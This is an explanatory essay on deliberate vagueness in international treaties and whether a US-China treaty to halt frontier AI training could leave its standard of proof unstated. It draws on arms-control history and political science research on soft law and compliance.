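# Deliberate vagueness in arms control treaties and the standard of proof for an AI training halt

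## What is constructive ambiguity, and which part of an AI halt commitment could be left vague?

Constructive ambiguity is wording that negotiators leave open on purpose so that parties who disagree can accept the same text. It appears in peace agreements, trade treaties and United Nations Security Council resolutions, usually on the few points where clear wording would make a party refuse to sign. Martínez Esponda (2023), in *Norm-instability as a Strategy in International Lawmaking*, quotes a dictionary of diplomacy that defines it as "the deliberate use of ambiguous language on a sensitive issue" for some political purpose.

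People who want an international halt to AI training may soon face the same drafting choice. They propose that states make a halt commitment, a promise to stop or pause frontier AI training (the training of the most capable general AI models of the day) if a stated condition is met. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one version, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's summary in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, states would pause AI when AI safety institutes, the bodies that test advanced models, determine that its risks have become unacceptable. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, have signed no such agreement. If they ever negotiate one, the drafters will have to specify how much evidence triggers the halt or choose to leave that out.

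### Kissinger and the phrase

Most accounts credit the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to Henry Kissinger, national security adviser and then secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford. The legal scholar Michael Byers calls it "generally attributed" to him in *Still agreeing to disagree*. *James Sebenius is co-author of “Kissinger the Negotiator”*, the Nixon Foundation's write-up of a 2018 interview with the Harvard professor, says without qualification that the term was Kissinger's own. Sebenius takes it to mean agreements that let people go forward in ways they would like but cannot openly express, often because of domestic politics. His example is the American-Chinese communiqué of February 1972, which referred to Chinese unity without American support for the claims of either Beijing or Taipei.

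Brookings' *When Ambiguity is Destructive*, a 2014 opinion piece, goes further and wrongly names Kissinger as the first to use the technique, in the 1970s. The Security Council adopted the most famous example in November 1967, more than a year before Kissinger entered the White House. Neither the Nixon Foundation nor Brookings cites a text in which he coined the phrase, so it is safest to say that he made it famous. Time magazine's *The Uses and Abuses of Ambiguity* applied the phrase to the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel in 1978, remarking that each signatory could proclaim agreement while holding to a different interpretation.

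Diplomats call an ambiguity "constructive" because of its purpose, although the word sounds like a judgment of the result. An agreement can therefore contain constructive ambiguity and still fail. The Brookings piece uses the term for the Israeli-Palestinian Oslo accords while arguing that the ambiguity wrecked them.

The term also does not cover a government that keeps its own plans secret, as some do about their nuclear weapons. According to a commentary on Russian foreign policy in YaleGlobal, ambiguity that all sides of a negotiation agree to can end the talks on a positive note and prevent escalation, while ambiguity that one state practises alone makes world affairs less predictable.

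### Ambiguity, vagueness, silence and error

In the strict sense, an ambiguous phrase has two or more definite readings that cannot be true together. Pehar (2005), in *Diplomatic Ambiguity*, gives the example "The spy put out the torch", which can mean that the spy displayed the torch or extinguished it. A reader knows both meanings and lacks only the context to choose between them. In a treaty, according to Pehar, one party settles on meaning A and the other on meaning B, and each hopes, at least for the time being, that the provision contains enough to satisfy it.

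A vague word, unlike an ambiguous one, has a single meaning with no sharp edge, like "tall" or "serious". One example is in *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for stopping the race to superhuman AI. It would let an international agency pause a training run when monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". A model that could design a pandemic virus unaided would surely qualify and one that had merely improved at chess would not, but governments could argue over the many models in between. The same article also sets a precise limit, banning training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

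Drafters can also stay silent on a point. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, describes how this happened in the 1979 convention against hostage-taking. Three years earlier, Israel had raided Entebbe airport in Uganda to free hostages. Developing states feared more such interventions, while developed states wanted as much freedom as possible to protect their nationals. The delegates avoided the question of whether the raid was legal because arguing about it could have broken up the talks. The finished convention neither grants nor denies a right to use force to rescue hostages on another state's territory. Because it has no wording on this point to interpret, whoever applies it must look elsewhere for the answer, such as to general international law or the past conduct of states.

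Scholars differ on whether silence counts as constructive ambiguity. Martínez Esponda limits the term to the language of formal negotiations and puts silences in a broader class of behaviour that keeps legal rules unstable. Byers, by contrast, counts the hostages convention among his intentional ambiguities. Byers's approach is better for treaty texts, because delegates who agree to delete a sentence have bargained over the text just as much as delegates who agree on a vague adjective. That reasoning does not cover a foreign minister who later declines to comment on a rule.

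Mistakes can also produce any of these effects. Delegates work on complicated issues under time pressure, and Byers regards some unintended ambiguity as almost inevitable. Deliberate and accidental ambiguity may look identical in the text, since the difference is in what the negotiators knew, but sometimes the circumstances show which it was. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property allows members to exclude plants from patents, then in the next sentence requires them to protect plant varieties by patents or an equivalent system. Byers infers that the conflict was deliberate, because it is so obvious and because the members promised to review that provision after four years. His inference is fair, but draft texts are better evidence. If one delegation had proposed a rule and the others had voted it down, haste could not explain its absence.

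Resolution 242, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in November 1967, contains a clause that can be read in two ways and leaves another matter unaddressed. It followed the Six-Day War, in which Israel captured territory from Egypt, Jordan and Syria. According to Pehar, the Arab states and the Soviet Union wanted Israel to withdraw from all of that land, while Israel and the United States wanted room to revise the pre-war borders. The English text calls for withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", with no "the" or "all". The French text has *des territoires occupés*, "from the occupied territories", which more strongly suggests all of them. Byers cites the French jurist Guy de Lacharrière's explanation that some delegates would accept the text only in French and others only in English, which made the mismatch a condition of adoption. The resolution also doesn't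 specify which party should take which steps, an omission Pehar attributes to its brevity.

### The six elements of a trigger

In an arms treaty or an AI treaty, a trigger is the condition that sets off a required response once somebody finds that it holds. A working trigger clause needs answers to six questions. What has to happen? What evidence counts? How strong must that evidence be? Who decides? What must the parties then do, and when may they stop doing it? An invented clause can answer all six:

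> If the Inspection Panel finds clear and convincing evidence, from test results and site inspections, that an AI model can design a more capable successor without human help, each party shall within seven days stop all training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Training may resume when the Panel certifies that the safeguards in Annex B work.

Drafters could open up any part of it while leaving the rest alone.

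| Element | Fixed wording | Open wording |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | a model can design a more capable successor without human help | a model has dangerous capabilities |
| Evidence that counts | test results and site inspections | all relevant information |
| Standard of proof | by clear and convincing evidence | no words at all |
| Finder | the Inspection Panel finds | it becomes apparent |
| Required response | within seven days stop all training runs above 10²⁵ operations | take appropriate measures |
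| Rule for lifting the halt | when the Panel certifies that the safeguards in Annex B work | when the danger has passed |

Most of the open versions are obviously vague. A lawyer who reads "appropriate measures" will ask which measures are appropriate, and one who reads "it becomes apparent" will ask who has to notice. The standard of proof is unusual because drafters can remove it and the clause will still look complete. Without "and by clear and convincing evidence", the clause still provides that if the Panel finds X, the parties do Y, and the word "finds" makes the omission hard to notice. Drafters could also choose a vague standard, such as "sufficient evidence" or "credible evidence", which establishes that there is a threshold but doesn't specify it.

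The existing proposals already follow this pattern. Under *Article IV*, an agency called the ISIA makes the finding from its own monitoring and orders a pause, which lasts until the agency deems it safe to go on. The condition is vague, and the only wording on the standard of proof is the verb "indicates", which hints at a low bar but doesn't set one. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in its one-sentence form, has safety institutes "determine" that risks are unacceptable, but doesn't say how sure they must be. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) concentrates on the condition, which it calls a "tripwire capability", meaning an ability that would call for extra safeguards if a model had it. According to a commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS), the AI developer Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that a pause would need a stated trigger,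 a rule for ending it and somebody to judge both. That list didn't include the strength of the evidence as a separate item either.

The effect of an ambiguity depends on which element the drafters leave open. Byers's main case is Security Council Resolution 1441 of November 2002, on Iraq's weapons. The Council declared Iraq in "material breach" of earlier resolutions, warned of "serious consequences", and undertook to convene "to consider the situation" if inspectors reported further failures. States disagreed about whether the Council had to take another decision before anyone could use force. The British government argued that it did not, because the members had written "consider" and had not adopted a proposal to require a decision. Opponents of the war replied that the resolution attached no legal consequence to a breach and lacked the phrase "all necessary means", the Council's usual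 signal for force. Byers thinks both cases are plausible and the ambiguity was almost certainly intended, or at least evident to every member. The resolution left open who would decide whether Iraq had violated its terms and what response would follow. If a halt clause left the same two points open, Washington and Beijing could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether anyone had to stop training. A clause that names who decides and omits only the standard of proof leaves less room for disagreement, because the decision-maker must apply some threshold to reach a decision.

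### How sure is sure enough?

The missing element is a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be before a fact-finder treats a fact as established. Courts have long experience with such standards, and lawyers commonly distinguish four.

- **Reasonable grounds** is the lowest. There must be specific facts that would lead a sensible person to believe the claim, though other explanations may remain open. Judges of the International Criminal Court apply it when they issue arrest warrants.
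- **Balance of probabilities** means more likely than not. It is the ordinary rule in civil lawsuits in England, and American lawyers call it preponderance of the evidence.
- **Clear and convincing evidence** requires the claim to be highly probable. American courts use it where a civil case threatens something graver than money, such as confinement in a psychiatric hospital.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt** is the rule for criminal convictions. No sensible alternative explanation may survive.

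The balance of probabilities means a likelihood above 50 percent. The other standards have no natural number, and courts mostly refuse to give them one. People who do assign rough figures tend to put clear and convincing evidence at around 75 percent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90 percent or higher.

Suppose the Panel in the invented clause tests a model and concludes that there is a 60 percent chance it can design its own successor. Training stops in seven days if the standard of proof is reasonable grounds or the balance of probabilities, but continues under either of the stricter standards.

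Why would governments disagree about where to set the bar? A little arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the cost of missing a real danger, and *F* the cost of a needless halt. Halting is the better bet when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which works out to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Two governments can trust the same laboratory and read the same report but still want different standards of proof, because they weigh the stakes differently. A government that thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless halt should want to stop training when the probability of danger exceeds 10 percent. One that thinks the two are equally bad should wait for 50 percent, and one that fears losing its technological lead three times as much as it fears the model should wait for 75 percent. More testing will not resolve this kind of disagreement, and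 diplomats use open wording to deal with it.

People often confuse the burden of proof with the standard of proof. The standard sets how strong the evidence must be, while the burden determines which side loses when the evidence falls short. Suppose the probability of danger is still the Panel's 60 percent, and clear and convincing evidence means 75 percent. If the state demanding a halt must prove danger, training continues because 60 percent is not enough. If the state doing the training must prove safety, training stops because the probability of safety is only 40 percent. On the balance of probabilities, the burden would matter only if danger and safety were equally likely, but the higher the standard, the more often the burden decides the outcome. The burden can also shift partway through. Under *Article IV*, the agency needs some indication of trouble to order a pause, but the pause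 then lasts until the agency deems the run safe, so from that point on doubt counts against the state that wants to resume.

A halt treaty could therefore specify the condition that triggers a halt, the evidence to be considered, who decides whether the condition is met, the response, and the rule for lifting the halt, but leave the standard of proof unspecified. This would make the text somewhat less precise, though its obligation (how far it legally binds) and its delegation (what outsiders may decide under it) could stay as strong as before. How much more willing would the United States and China be to sign without an agreed standard, and what problems would its absence cause when one of them invoked the trigger against the other?

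## Why do states sign vague texts, and do they keep them?

Political scientists explain vague treaties mostly by the disadvantages that precision would have for the governments that sign. Their explanation starts from a framework for describing how "legal" a text is. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sets out three scales: obligation (how far the text legally binds those who accept it), precision (how far its wording settles what they must, may or may not do), and delegation (how far third parties, such as courts or inspectors, may interpret, apply and enforce it).

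Drafters can set each scale separately. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives outsiders almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West accord on security and cooperation, is moderately precise and expressly not binding. If each of the three scales can be only high or low, there are eight combinations, which Abbott and colleagues list roughly from hardest law to softest.

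| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | European Community law; World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property; International Criminal Court |
| High | Low | High | Early European competition law |
| High | High | Low | US-Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol on ozone |
| Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, a 1992 UN plan for sustainable development |
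| High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on ozone |
| Low | Low | Moderate | World Bank; UN specialized agencies |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act; technical standards |
| Low | Low | Low | Group of Seven; spheres of influence |

Fully hard law is binding, precise and backed by delegation to bodies such as courts, and soft law is weaker on at least one of the three. The ranking of legal forms from hard to soft gives obligation the most weight and precision the least, so a binding text with vague rules and strong courts comes second. The order is less clear further down. Agenda 21 is very detailed but binds nobody, while the Vienna Convention binds its members to commitments so general that some do little more than encourage action, and it is hard to say which is more like law. Governments use these middle forms when they disagree about the rules and want to keep their freedom to decide.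 The World Bank's position instead reflects the discretion its member states give its staff because they want professional judgement with some politics in it. Spheres of influence, at the bottom, are largely tacit.

European competition law is binding and vague, but courts settle what it means. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community in 1957 banned some conduct by name, such as agreements between firms to fix prices. Its drafters could not foresee every way of rigging a market, so they also banned any agreement whose object or effect was to distort competition. That phrase could mean almost anything in 1957, but European judges and regulators applied it to one case after another until firms had a large body of fairly clear law. American antitrust law grew in the same way, from a statute against conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Abbott and colleagues regard binding but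 vague rules, when courts interpret them, as virtually equal to the hardest form of law.

The US-Soviet arms control treaties were binding and precise, and had no court to interpret them. Without a court, a treaty's vague rules are usually interpreted "by the very actors whose conduct they are intended to govern", and no legislature can overrule a self-serving reading. Arms control negotiators therefore had to write into the text what European drafters could leave to judges. Most arms control agreements do contain one very vague trigger, a clause that lets a party withdraw if that party itself decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The clause sets no standard of proof for that decision.

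A halt treaty without a standard of proof could resemble early competition law if an Inspection Panel has authority to make the finding, because the Panel can work out a threshold over successive cases. If each government makes the finding for itself, the treaty is closer to the Vienna Convention. The comparison with competition law is limited, because Europe's judges heard cartel cases regularly and a mistake in one case did limited harm. A halt panel might hear one serious case in ten years, and the two sides would be disputing the threshold during that case.

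Vague wording can also weaken obligation, although precision and obligation are in theory separate scales. According to State Department guidance on treaties, which Abbott and colleagues cite, very general undertakings with no criteria for performance often reflect an intention not to be bound. But vague wording is not always lenient. Drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow to 40 at a sign reading "drive slowly" and not slow down at all for one that sets the limit at 55. A cautious government could likewise treat a missing standard of proof as a low one and halt training early, but nobody could hold a less cautious government to the same reading.

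### Four reasons to prefer soft law

In a companion article, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five scholars who made the table, gave four main reasons why governments so often choose soft law even though hard law makes promises more believable.

The first reason states sign vague texts is that precise ones are harder to negotiate. Lawyers, ministries and often a legislature have to approve every line of a binding treaty, and the work grows with the number of parties and the novelty of the subject. To choose between "reasonable grounds" and "clear and convincing evidence", Washington and Beijing would each have to guess which standard would favour it in future disputes. By leaving the standard out, they can avoid or at least postpone an argument over it.

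Their next reason is sovereignty cost, meaning the freedom of decision a state gives up by accepting a rule or an outside judge. Loose wording normally limits this loss because the state can decide for itself what it has promised. But if an outside body has the authority to interpret the text, vagueness gives freedom to that body instead. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, the United States called for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" because it wanted to avoid a broad grant of power. In the case of a halt commitment, a government that trusted the Inspection Panel might not mind a missing standard of proof. One that feared the Panel would want the standard written down, and probably a high one, and might refuse to sign a treaty that left it out.

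Abbott and Snidal's third reason is uncertainty. Governments often can't tell how a rule will work out, and a vague one lets them learn before they commit to details. This reason applies well to AI training, since nobody knows what traces a model would leave if it were becoming able to design its successor. Abbott and Snidal note that states can instead write a precise rule and agree in advance to renegotiate it.

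The last reason is that vague text makes compromise easier. Strong and weak states, or enthusiasts and sceptics, can accept a common framework and narrow their differences later. States did this to protect the ozone layer, agreeing a general convention in 1985 and a precise protocol in 1987. This approach depends on the parties narrowing their differences before anyone has to apply the vague part.

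Another reason states sign vague texts is that punishing a breach leaves the parties worse off overall. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman, 2003) compares treaties with private contracts. A firm that breaks a contract usually pays damages, so the other firm gains what the first loses. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation or suffers retaliation, and its partner gains little or nothing from that. Both states know this when they sign.

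An invented example shows how this can make a weaker agreement attractive. Suppose two states together lose 30 units if there is a breach, and binding law cuts the chance of one from 30 percent to 20 percent. The extra deterrence is then worth 3 units. Suppose also that sanctions destroy 40 units after a breach of binding law but only 10 after a breach of a non-binding promise. Binding law then raises the expected loss from sanctions from 3 to 8, which is more than deterrence gains, so the two states do better with the non-binding promise. If they would lose 300 units from a breach instead of 30, deterrence is worth 30 and binding law is better. Governments that accept the case for a halt believe a breach could be catastrophic, so under Guzman's argument they have little reason to want a weak treaty. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated has more reason to want one.

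### Bargaining over terms that will last

Governments that all want an agreement can still spend years disagreeing about its terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models this as two linked phases. In the bargaining phase, states choose among several possible deals. They all prefer any of these deals to none but rank the deals differently, and each can hold out in the hope that the other will give way first. In the enforcement phase, each state is tempted to cheat on the chosen deal but is restrained by the threat of retaliation. For example, a state may hold back from shooting down a rival's spy satellites because the rival would shoot down its satellites in return.

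That threat works only if states care enough about future dealings, which scholars call a long shadow of the future. Earlier theorists concluded that a long shadow helps cooperation. Fearon agrees that it makes a deal easier to enforce, but points out that it also gives states more reason to bargain hard, because they will live with the terms for longer. States may therefore take longer to agree on a text that they expect to last and to be enforced. Fearon suggests that his account explains the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the earlier theory does.

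Fearon's model does not deal with vague wording, but it is a short step from his argument to a theory of it. Take a state that prefers its own wording to its rival's. Let *g* be the yearly benefit of getting that wording, *T* the number of years the treaty will last, and *q* the probability that the wording will be enforced when it matters. Let *h* be the chance that one more year of holding out makes the rival give way, and *c* the cost of a year without a treaty. Holding out makes sense when

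*h* × *q* × *g* × *T* > *c*.

Suppose *g* is 2, *T* is 20, *h* is one in four and *c* is 4. If enforcement is 90 percent likely, the left side is 9, which is more than *c*, so the state holds out. If vague wording cuts the probability of enforcement to 30 percent, the left side falls to 3, which is less than *c*, so the state signs. Constructive ambiguity lowers the stakes because a state gains less by fighting over words that may never be enforced.

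But an agreement that is less likely to be enforced is also worth less, so a state loses less by going a year without it. If vagueness weakens the whole treaty as much as it weakens the disputed term, the loss from delay falls from 4 to about 1.3. The expected gain from holding out is still 3, so the state keeps holding out. Vague wording speeds up signature only when it reduces the stakes of the dispute by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of the treaty.

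Whether a halt treaty can meet that condition depends on how strong the two governments expect the evidence of danger to be. The standard of proof is part of the trigger, which is what makes the treaty worth having. If both expect a real danger to produce overwhelming evidence, the exact standard would matter in few cases, and they could leave it open without losing much. If they expect most warnings to be about as uncertain as the Panel's 60 percent, an open standard leaves them unsure whether the treaty would ever stop anything. A review after five years would reduce the stakes in a different way. With enforcement still at 90 percent but *T* at 5, the left side is 2.25, and the state signs a precise text that it knows it can reopen.

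### Honest disagreement or evasion?

In 1993 the American lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that a government that signs a vague treaty and later does something the other parties regard as a breach may well be acting in good faith. In their view, most states intend to keep most of their treaties. When states fall short, it is often because the text does not settle the question, they lack the means to comply, or compliance takes time. The Chayeses agreed that precise language makes compliance more likely, but for most failures they recommended consultation, better information and practical help, and they put little faith in sanctions.

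George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that good compliance records prove much less than they seem to, because states tend to promise what they were going to do anyway. For example, if the United States and China agreed not to train models larger than either could afford, both would comply perfectly without changing their behavior. Downs and his co-authors called an agreement deep when it requires states to act very differently from how they otherwise would have. The deeper the agreement, the more a party can gain by cheating, and the stronger the deterrent must be.

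Their reply also bears on ambiguity. In a shallow agreement, a government has little to gain from an eccentric reading of a vague clause, so a disagreement is probably honest, whereas in a deep one it has a strong motive to find the reading that suits it. A halt commitment would be about as deep as agreements get, since the leading state would have to give up its lead for as long as the halt lasted. Vagueness would also make motives hard to judge, because a government that sincerely believes a halt needs clear and convincing evidence would object to the Panel's finding in the same words as one that only wanted to delay.

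Koremenos (2012) examined a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations treaty register in *What's Left Out and Why?*. Only six offer assistance to parties that might struggle to comply, the remedy closest to the Chayeses' approach, while 77 provide for punishment. These counts seem to support Downs, but Koremenos adds that states may arrange assistance informally, which a count of clauses would miss.

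Only 8 of the 47 security agreements in Koremenos's sample (17 percent) have punishment clauses, compared with 46 percent of economic agreements and 44 percent of human rights agreements. She argues that states sometimes leave such clauses out deliberately. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has no formal punishment provisions, although its members have strong reasons to cheat and would suffer badly if others did. She thinks states understand the threat of punishment without having it written down. If she is right, a security treaty without a punishment clause is not necessarily weak.

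A standard of proof could be understood in the same way, without being written down, if the parties already held roughly the same view of it. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can all see that building a bomb in secret would have consequences, even if nobody has listed them. But if two governments leave out the standard of proof because they couldn't agree on it, they have no common understanding to rely on.

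### Filling the gap, and fighting over it

Vague treaties acquire meaning after signature, much of it from non-binding documents. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) uses the term "soft law" only for such documents, so a binding treaty with a vague clause is still hard law. It gives four reasons why states use non-binding instruments. One is the problem of wasteful sanctions that Guzman had described. Another is simple coordination, where everyone will follow a rule once somebody has picked one. The other two have more to do with gaps in a treaty.

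They call one of them international common law. When an international court or agency interprets a binding rule, its decision normally binds only the parties to that dispute, or nobody, but it still shapes what every other member expects the rule to mean. States that want deeper cooperation can get around the need for unanimous consent by creating a tribunal and letting its rulings pull reluctant members along. An Inspection Panel could set a standard of proof this way without any government having agreed to it. A reluctant government may foresee this and refuse to sign.

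Guzman and Meyer's other reason is that circumstances change. States may choose soft law because it lets some of them break an outdated rule with little penalty and so push everyone towards a better one. Guzman and Meyer admit that the low penalty also tempts states to break rules that are still good. In a field that changes as fast as AI, both effects would be strong. If an American administration declared the old understanding of "sufficient evidence" obsolete, it might be right, or it might only want to finish a training run.

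*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) argues that non-binding texts can weaken binding law as well as elaborate it or prepare the way for it. Other scholars had emphasized the two supporting roles, and Shaffer and Pollack accept that texts play them, above all when powerful states agree on the general approach. When powerful states disagree about who should gain and who should lose, they look for forums that favor them and promote new texts there to undermine the ones they dislike. Binding rules then become less predictable. Non-binding forums also work less well, because delegates who used to share information start to bargain over every phrase that someone might later quote in a dispute.

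Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food, which was partly about proof. A binding World Trade Organization agreement requires food safety restrictions to be backed by sufficient scientific evidence. European governments championed a separate treaty, the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which lets a country refuse a modified organism even when the science is uncertain. The United States never joined it. Each side could then point to a text that supported its own view of how much evidence a regulator needs.

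A halt treaty that left the standard of proof vague would invite the same contest. China could promote one set of guidelines for judging dangerous models in the UN bodies where it has most support, and the United States could promote another among its allies. Each would cite its own guidelines when the Panel reported. By Shaffer and Pollack's account, later texts would help settle the meaning only if the two governments had come to agree on the substance.

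### What happens to flexible promises

It is hard to measure whether precise wording improves compliance, because negotiators tend to use firm language for promises that are easy to keep and softer language for difficult ones. Firm clauses would then have the better compliance record even if the wording had no effect. To reduce this problem, Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, studied a text whose wording was largely accidental.

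In 1991 about fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days to discuss national human rights institutions, the agencies that monitor a government's conduct from inside the country. Few expected a formal document, but a four-member working group from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines drafted the Paris Principles behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted them on the last day without debate. Two years later the UN General Assembly endorsed them unchanged. The drafters knew little about the human rights ombudsmen of Latin America, so they made features typical of those offices optional or left them out.

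Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards each of 107 countries gave its institution. The Principles recommend eight in firm language, mostly with "shall", and nine in flexible language, mostly with "may", and omit the other five. Institutions that already existed in 1991 had 63 percent of the safeguards later worded firmly and 64 percent of those later worded flexibly. Minutes of the meeting show that the two kinds were also about equally controversial, so the drafters probably did not reserve firm wording for the easy items.

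An institution founded after the meeting had a 55 percent probability of having a given safeguard if the Principles omitted it and a 74 percent probability if they recommended it firmly. The Principles recommended nine safeguards flexibly, which made no measurable difference compared with omitting them. Firm wording had its largest effect in authoritarian states, where it raised the probability from 42 to 81 percent, compared with a rise from 60 to 73 percent in democracies.

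A comparison of institutions founded before and after the meeting gives a more worrying result.

| Probability that an institution has the safeguard | Founded before 1991 meeting | Founded after |
|---|---|---|
| Firm wording, democracies | 65% | 76% |
| Firm wording, authoritarian states | 65% | 81% |
| Flexible wording, democracies | 65% | 64% |
| Flexible wording, authoritarian states | 64% | 44% |

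Authoritarian governments apparently did more of what the text firmly required and less of what it only suggested. Linos and Pegram explain this as substitution, in which a government that wants credit for compliance but finds it burdensome puts its effort where critics can easily check. They treat the before-and-after result as tentative because it compares different countries and the authoritarian group has only about thirty.

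Their case study of Chile illustrates the argument. Most Latin American human rights institutions could hear complaints from individuals, and advocates wanted the same power for the one Chile created in 2009. A government minister replied, correctly, that the Paris Principles did not require it, and the new institution did not get the power. Without the Principles, Chile would probably have granted it, as most of its neighbours had.

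The finding suggests that under a halt treaty, governments would carry out the precise parts, such as registering data centres or admitting inspectors on fixed dates, and cite that record when they refused to act on a disputed warning. The comparison is inexact because a flexible item in the Paris Principles was a separate task that a state could skip, while a standard of proof governs when a firm duty begins. A government could therefore keep training indefinitely without breaking the seven-day limit in the invented clause, as long as it maintained that nobody had proved the condition.

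### Does vagueness win signatures?

Linos and Pegram also looked at a dozen countries where one might have expected an active institution but there was none. In most of them, civil war, dictatorship or isolation would probably have prevented one whatever the Principles required. They found tentative signs that Pakistan, Iran and China might have acted sooner if the firm recommendations had been more flexible. The evidence is weak, but China is one of the two governments whose signature a halt treaty most needs.

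Larger studies of participation come mostly from environmental law. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) used data on more than 200 treaties to test the common belief that demanding agreements attract fewer members. They found that specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Assistance for members increased participation substantially, and procedures for settling disputes tended to increase it too. The result for specific obligations is fragile, because in another version of the paper the effect was small and statistically insignificant. Taken at face value, the pattern favours a treaty that is loosely worded but still provides for inspections and a court. It is also some evidence against the idea that outside judges deter states from joining, though states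 may simply create courts for subjects on which they already trust each other.

Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, reached the opposite conclusion about wording. They scored five climate and ozone treaties on six criteria, including numerical targets, reporting and sanctions, and compared the scores with ratifications and carbon dioxide emissions from 1980 to 2018. Vaguer wording was associated with fewer ratifications and higher emissions. The result deserves little weight. They calculated each country's vagueness score by multiplying a treaty's vagueness by one if the country had ratified it and by zero if it had not, so the variable meant to explain ratification already depends on it. Two of the five treaties mainly address the ozone layer rather than carbon dioxide. The treaty they rate as most precise, the Kyoto Protocol, is the one the United States refused to ratify.

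Their theoretical model is more useful than their data. In it, vagueness attracts members when governments differ widely in their ability to carry out a treaty, because some would find a precise one too expensive. Among capable governments, precision can attract members instead, because a government that joins and accepts strict terms also raises the standard for the rest. The United States and China are both highly capable, and each would sign a halt treaty chiefly to restrain the other. Each should therefore worry at least as much about what a vague clause would let its rival do as about what a precise one would forbid at home.

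### From human rights to weapons

Security treaties differ from the treaties in these studies, so vague wording could work better or worse in them. A state that breaks an arms agreement can expect its rival to do the same, whereas no government can punish another for mistreating its citizens by mistreating its own. Linos and Pegram therefore regard human rights as a hard test of whether wording matters, and expect firm wording to matter at least as much in other fields. They are less sure that flexible wording would do as badly elsewhere, because governments that had bargained over every phrase might feel more committed to the result. But reciprocity works only if breaches are visible, and Beijing won't know when to retaliate if it can't tell whether Washington has ignored a vague clause or merely read it differently.

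Another difficulty is that a count of ratifications across a hundred or more countries gives every country the same weight, but a halt treaty could collect 150 signatures and still fail because one of two rivals had not signed. These studies also leave out talks that collapsed over a precise clause, which are the most important cases for judging whether vagueness helps states reach agreement. Because of that gap, statistics from other fields are better evidence about whether governments carry out vague promises than about whether two rivals would sign one.

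One recent experiment does concern weapons. *Convergent Flexibility* (2021, revised in January 2026 for the journal *International Organization*) reports on 450 professionals in national security law who entered a writing contest with $25,000 in prizes. Each wrote a brief on whether a treaty covered a hypothetical new technology. The experiment varied how precise the treaty was, how novel the technology was, and whether the client was a government that badly wanted permission to use it. Since the prizes went to persuasive briefs, the lawyers had to find a reading that would serve the client and still convince others.

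The results show that vague and general rules work differently, though political scientists had grouped both under imprecision. Lawyers can argue for either a permissive or a restrictive reading of a vague rule. A general rule covers a broad category. For example, a ban on "vehicles" in a park would have covered the motor car when it was invented, while a ban on "horse-drawn carriages" would not. In the study, lawyers reading general wording tended towards the same, more restrictive interpretation, even when the technology was new and the client wanted the opposite. Highly specific wording left new inventions outside the rule.

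Drafters of a halt treaty could word the condition in general terms. "Any system able to design a more capable successor" would cover even a model built by methods nobody has thought of yet. General wording does not work for a standard of proof, which is a point on a scale from weak evidence to strong, because no broader category would include all the candidate points and settle a dispute between them. If the drafters leave the standard out, lawyers in Washington and Beijing can each pick the point that suits their client, and *Convergent Flexibility* gives no reason to expect them to pick the same one.

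## What has deliberate vagueness bought and cost in arms control?

American and Soviet negotiators left important terms vague in several of the best-known arms treaties of the Cold War. Their governments have since published much of what the negotiators told each other and their own colleagues at the time, so for most of these treaties we can tell who wanted the vagueness, what they gained from it and what trouble it caused later.

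### SALT I and the "heavy" missile

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It was one of two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), and it froze launchers for long-range nuclear missiles for five years. The Americans worried most about the SS-9, the largest Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which many of them thought Moscow had built to destroy American missiles in their silos. Article II therefore barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones. The full text, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces in *Interim Agreement* (1972), defines neither word.

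The Americans asked for a definition of a heavy ICBM and proposed a dividing line of 70 cubic metres, according to *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (Koplow 1989), a law review article on disputes over arms treaties. The Soviet delegation replied that an agreed definition was not essential. Washington knew that Moscow was developing the SS-19, a missile larger than any existing light ICBM but smaller than the SS-9. The American line would have classified it as heavy.

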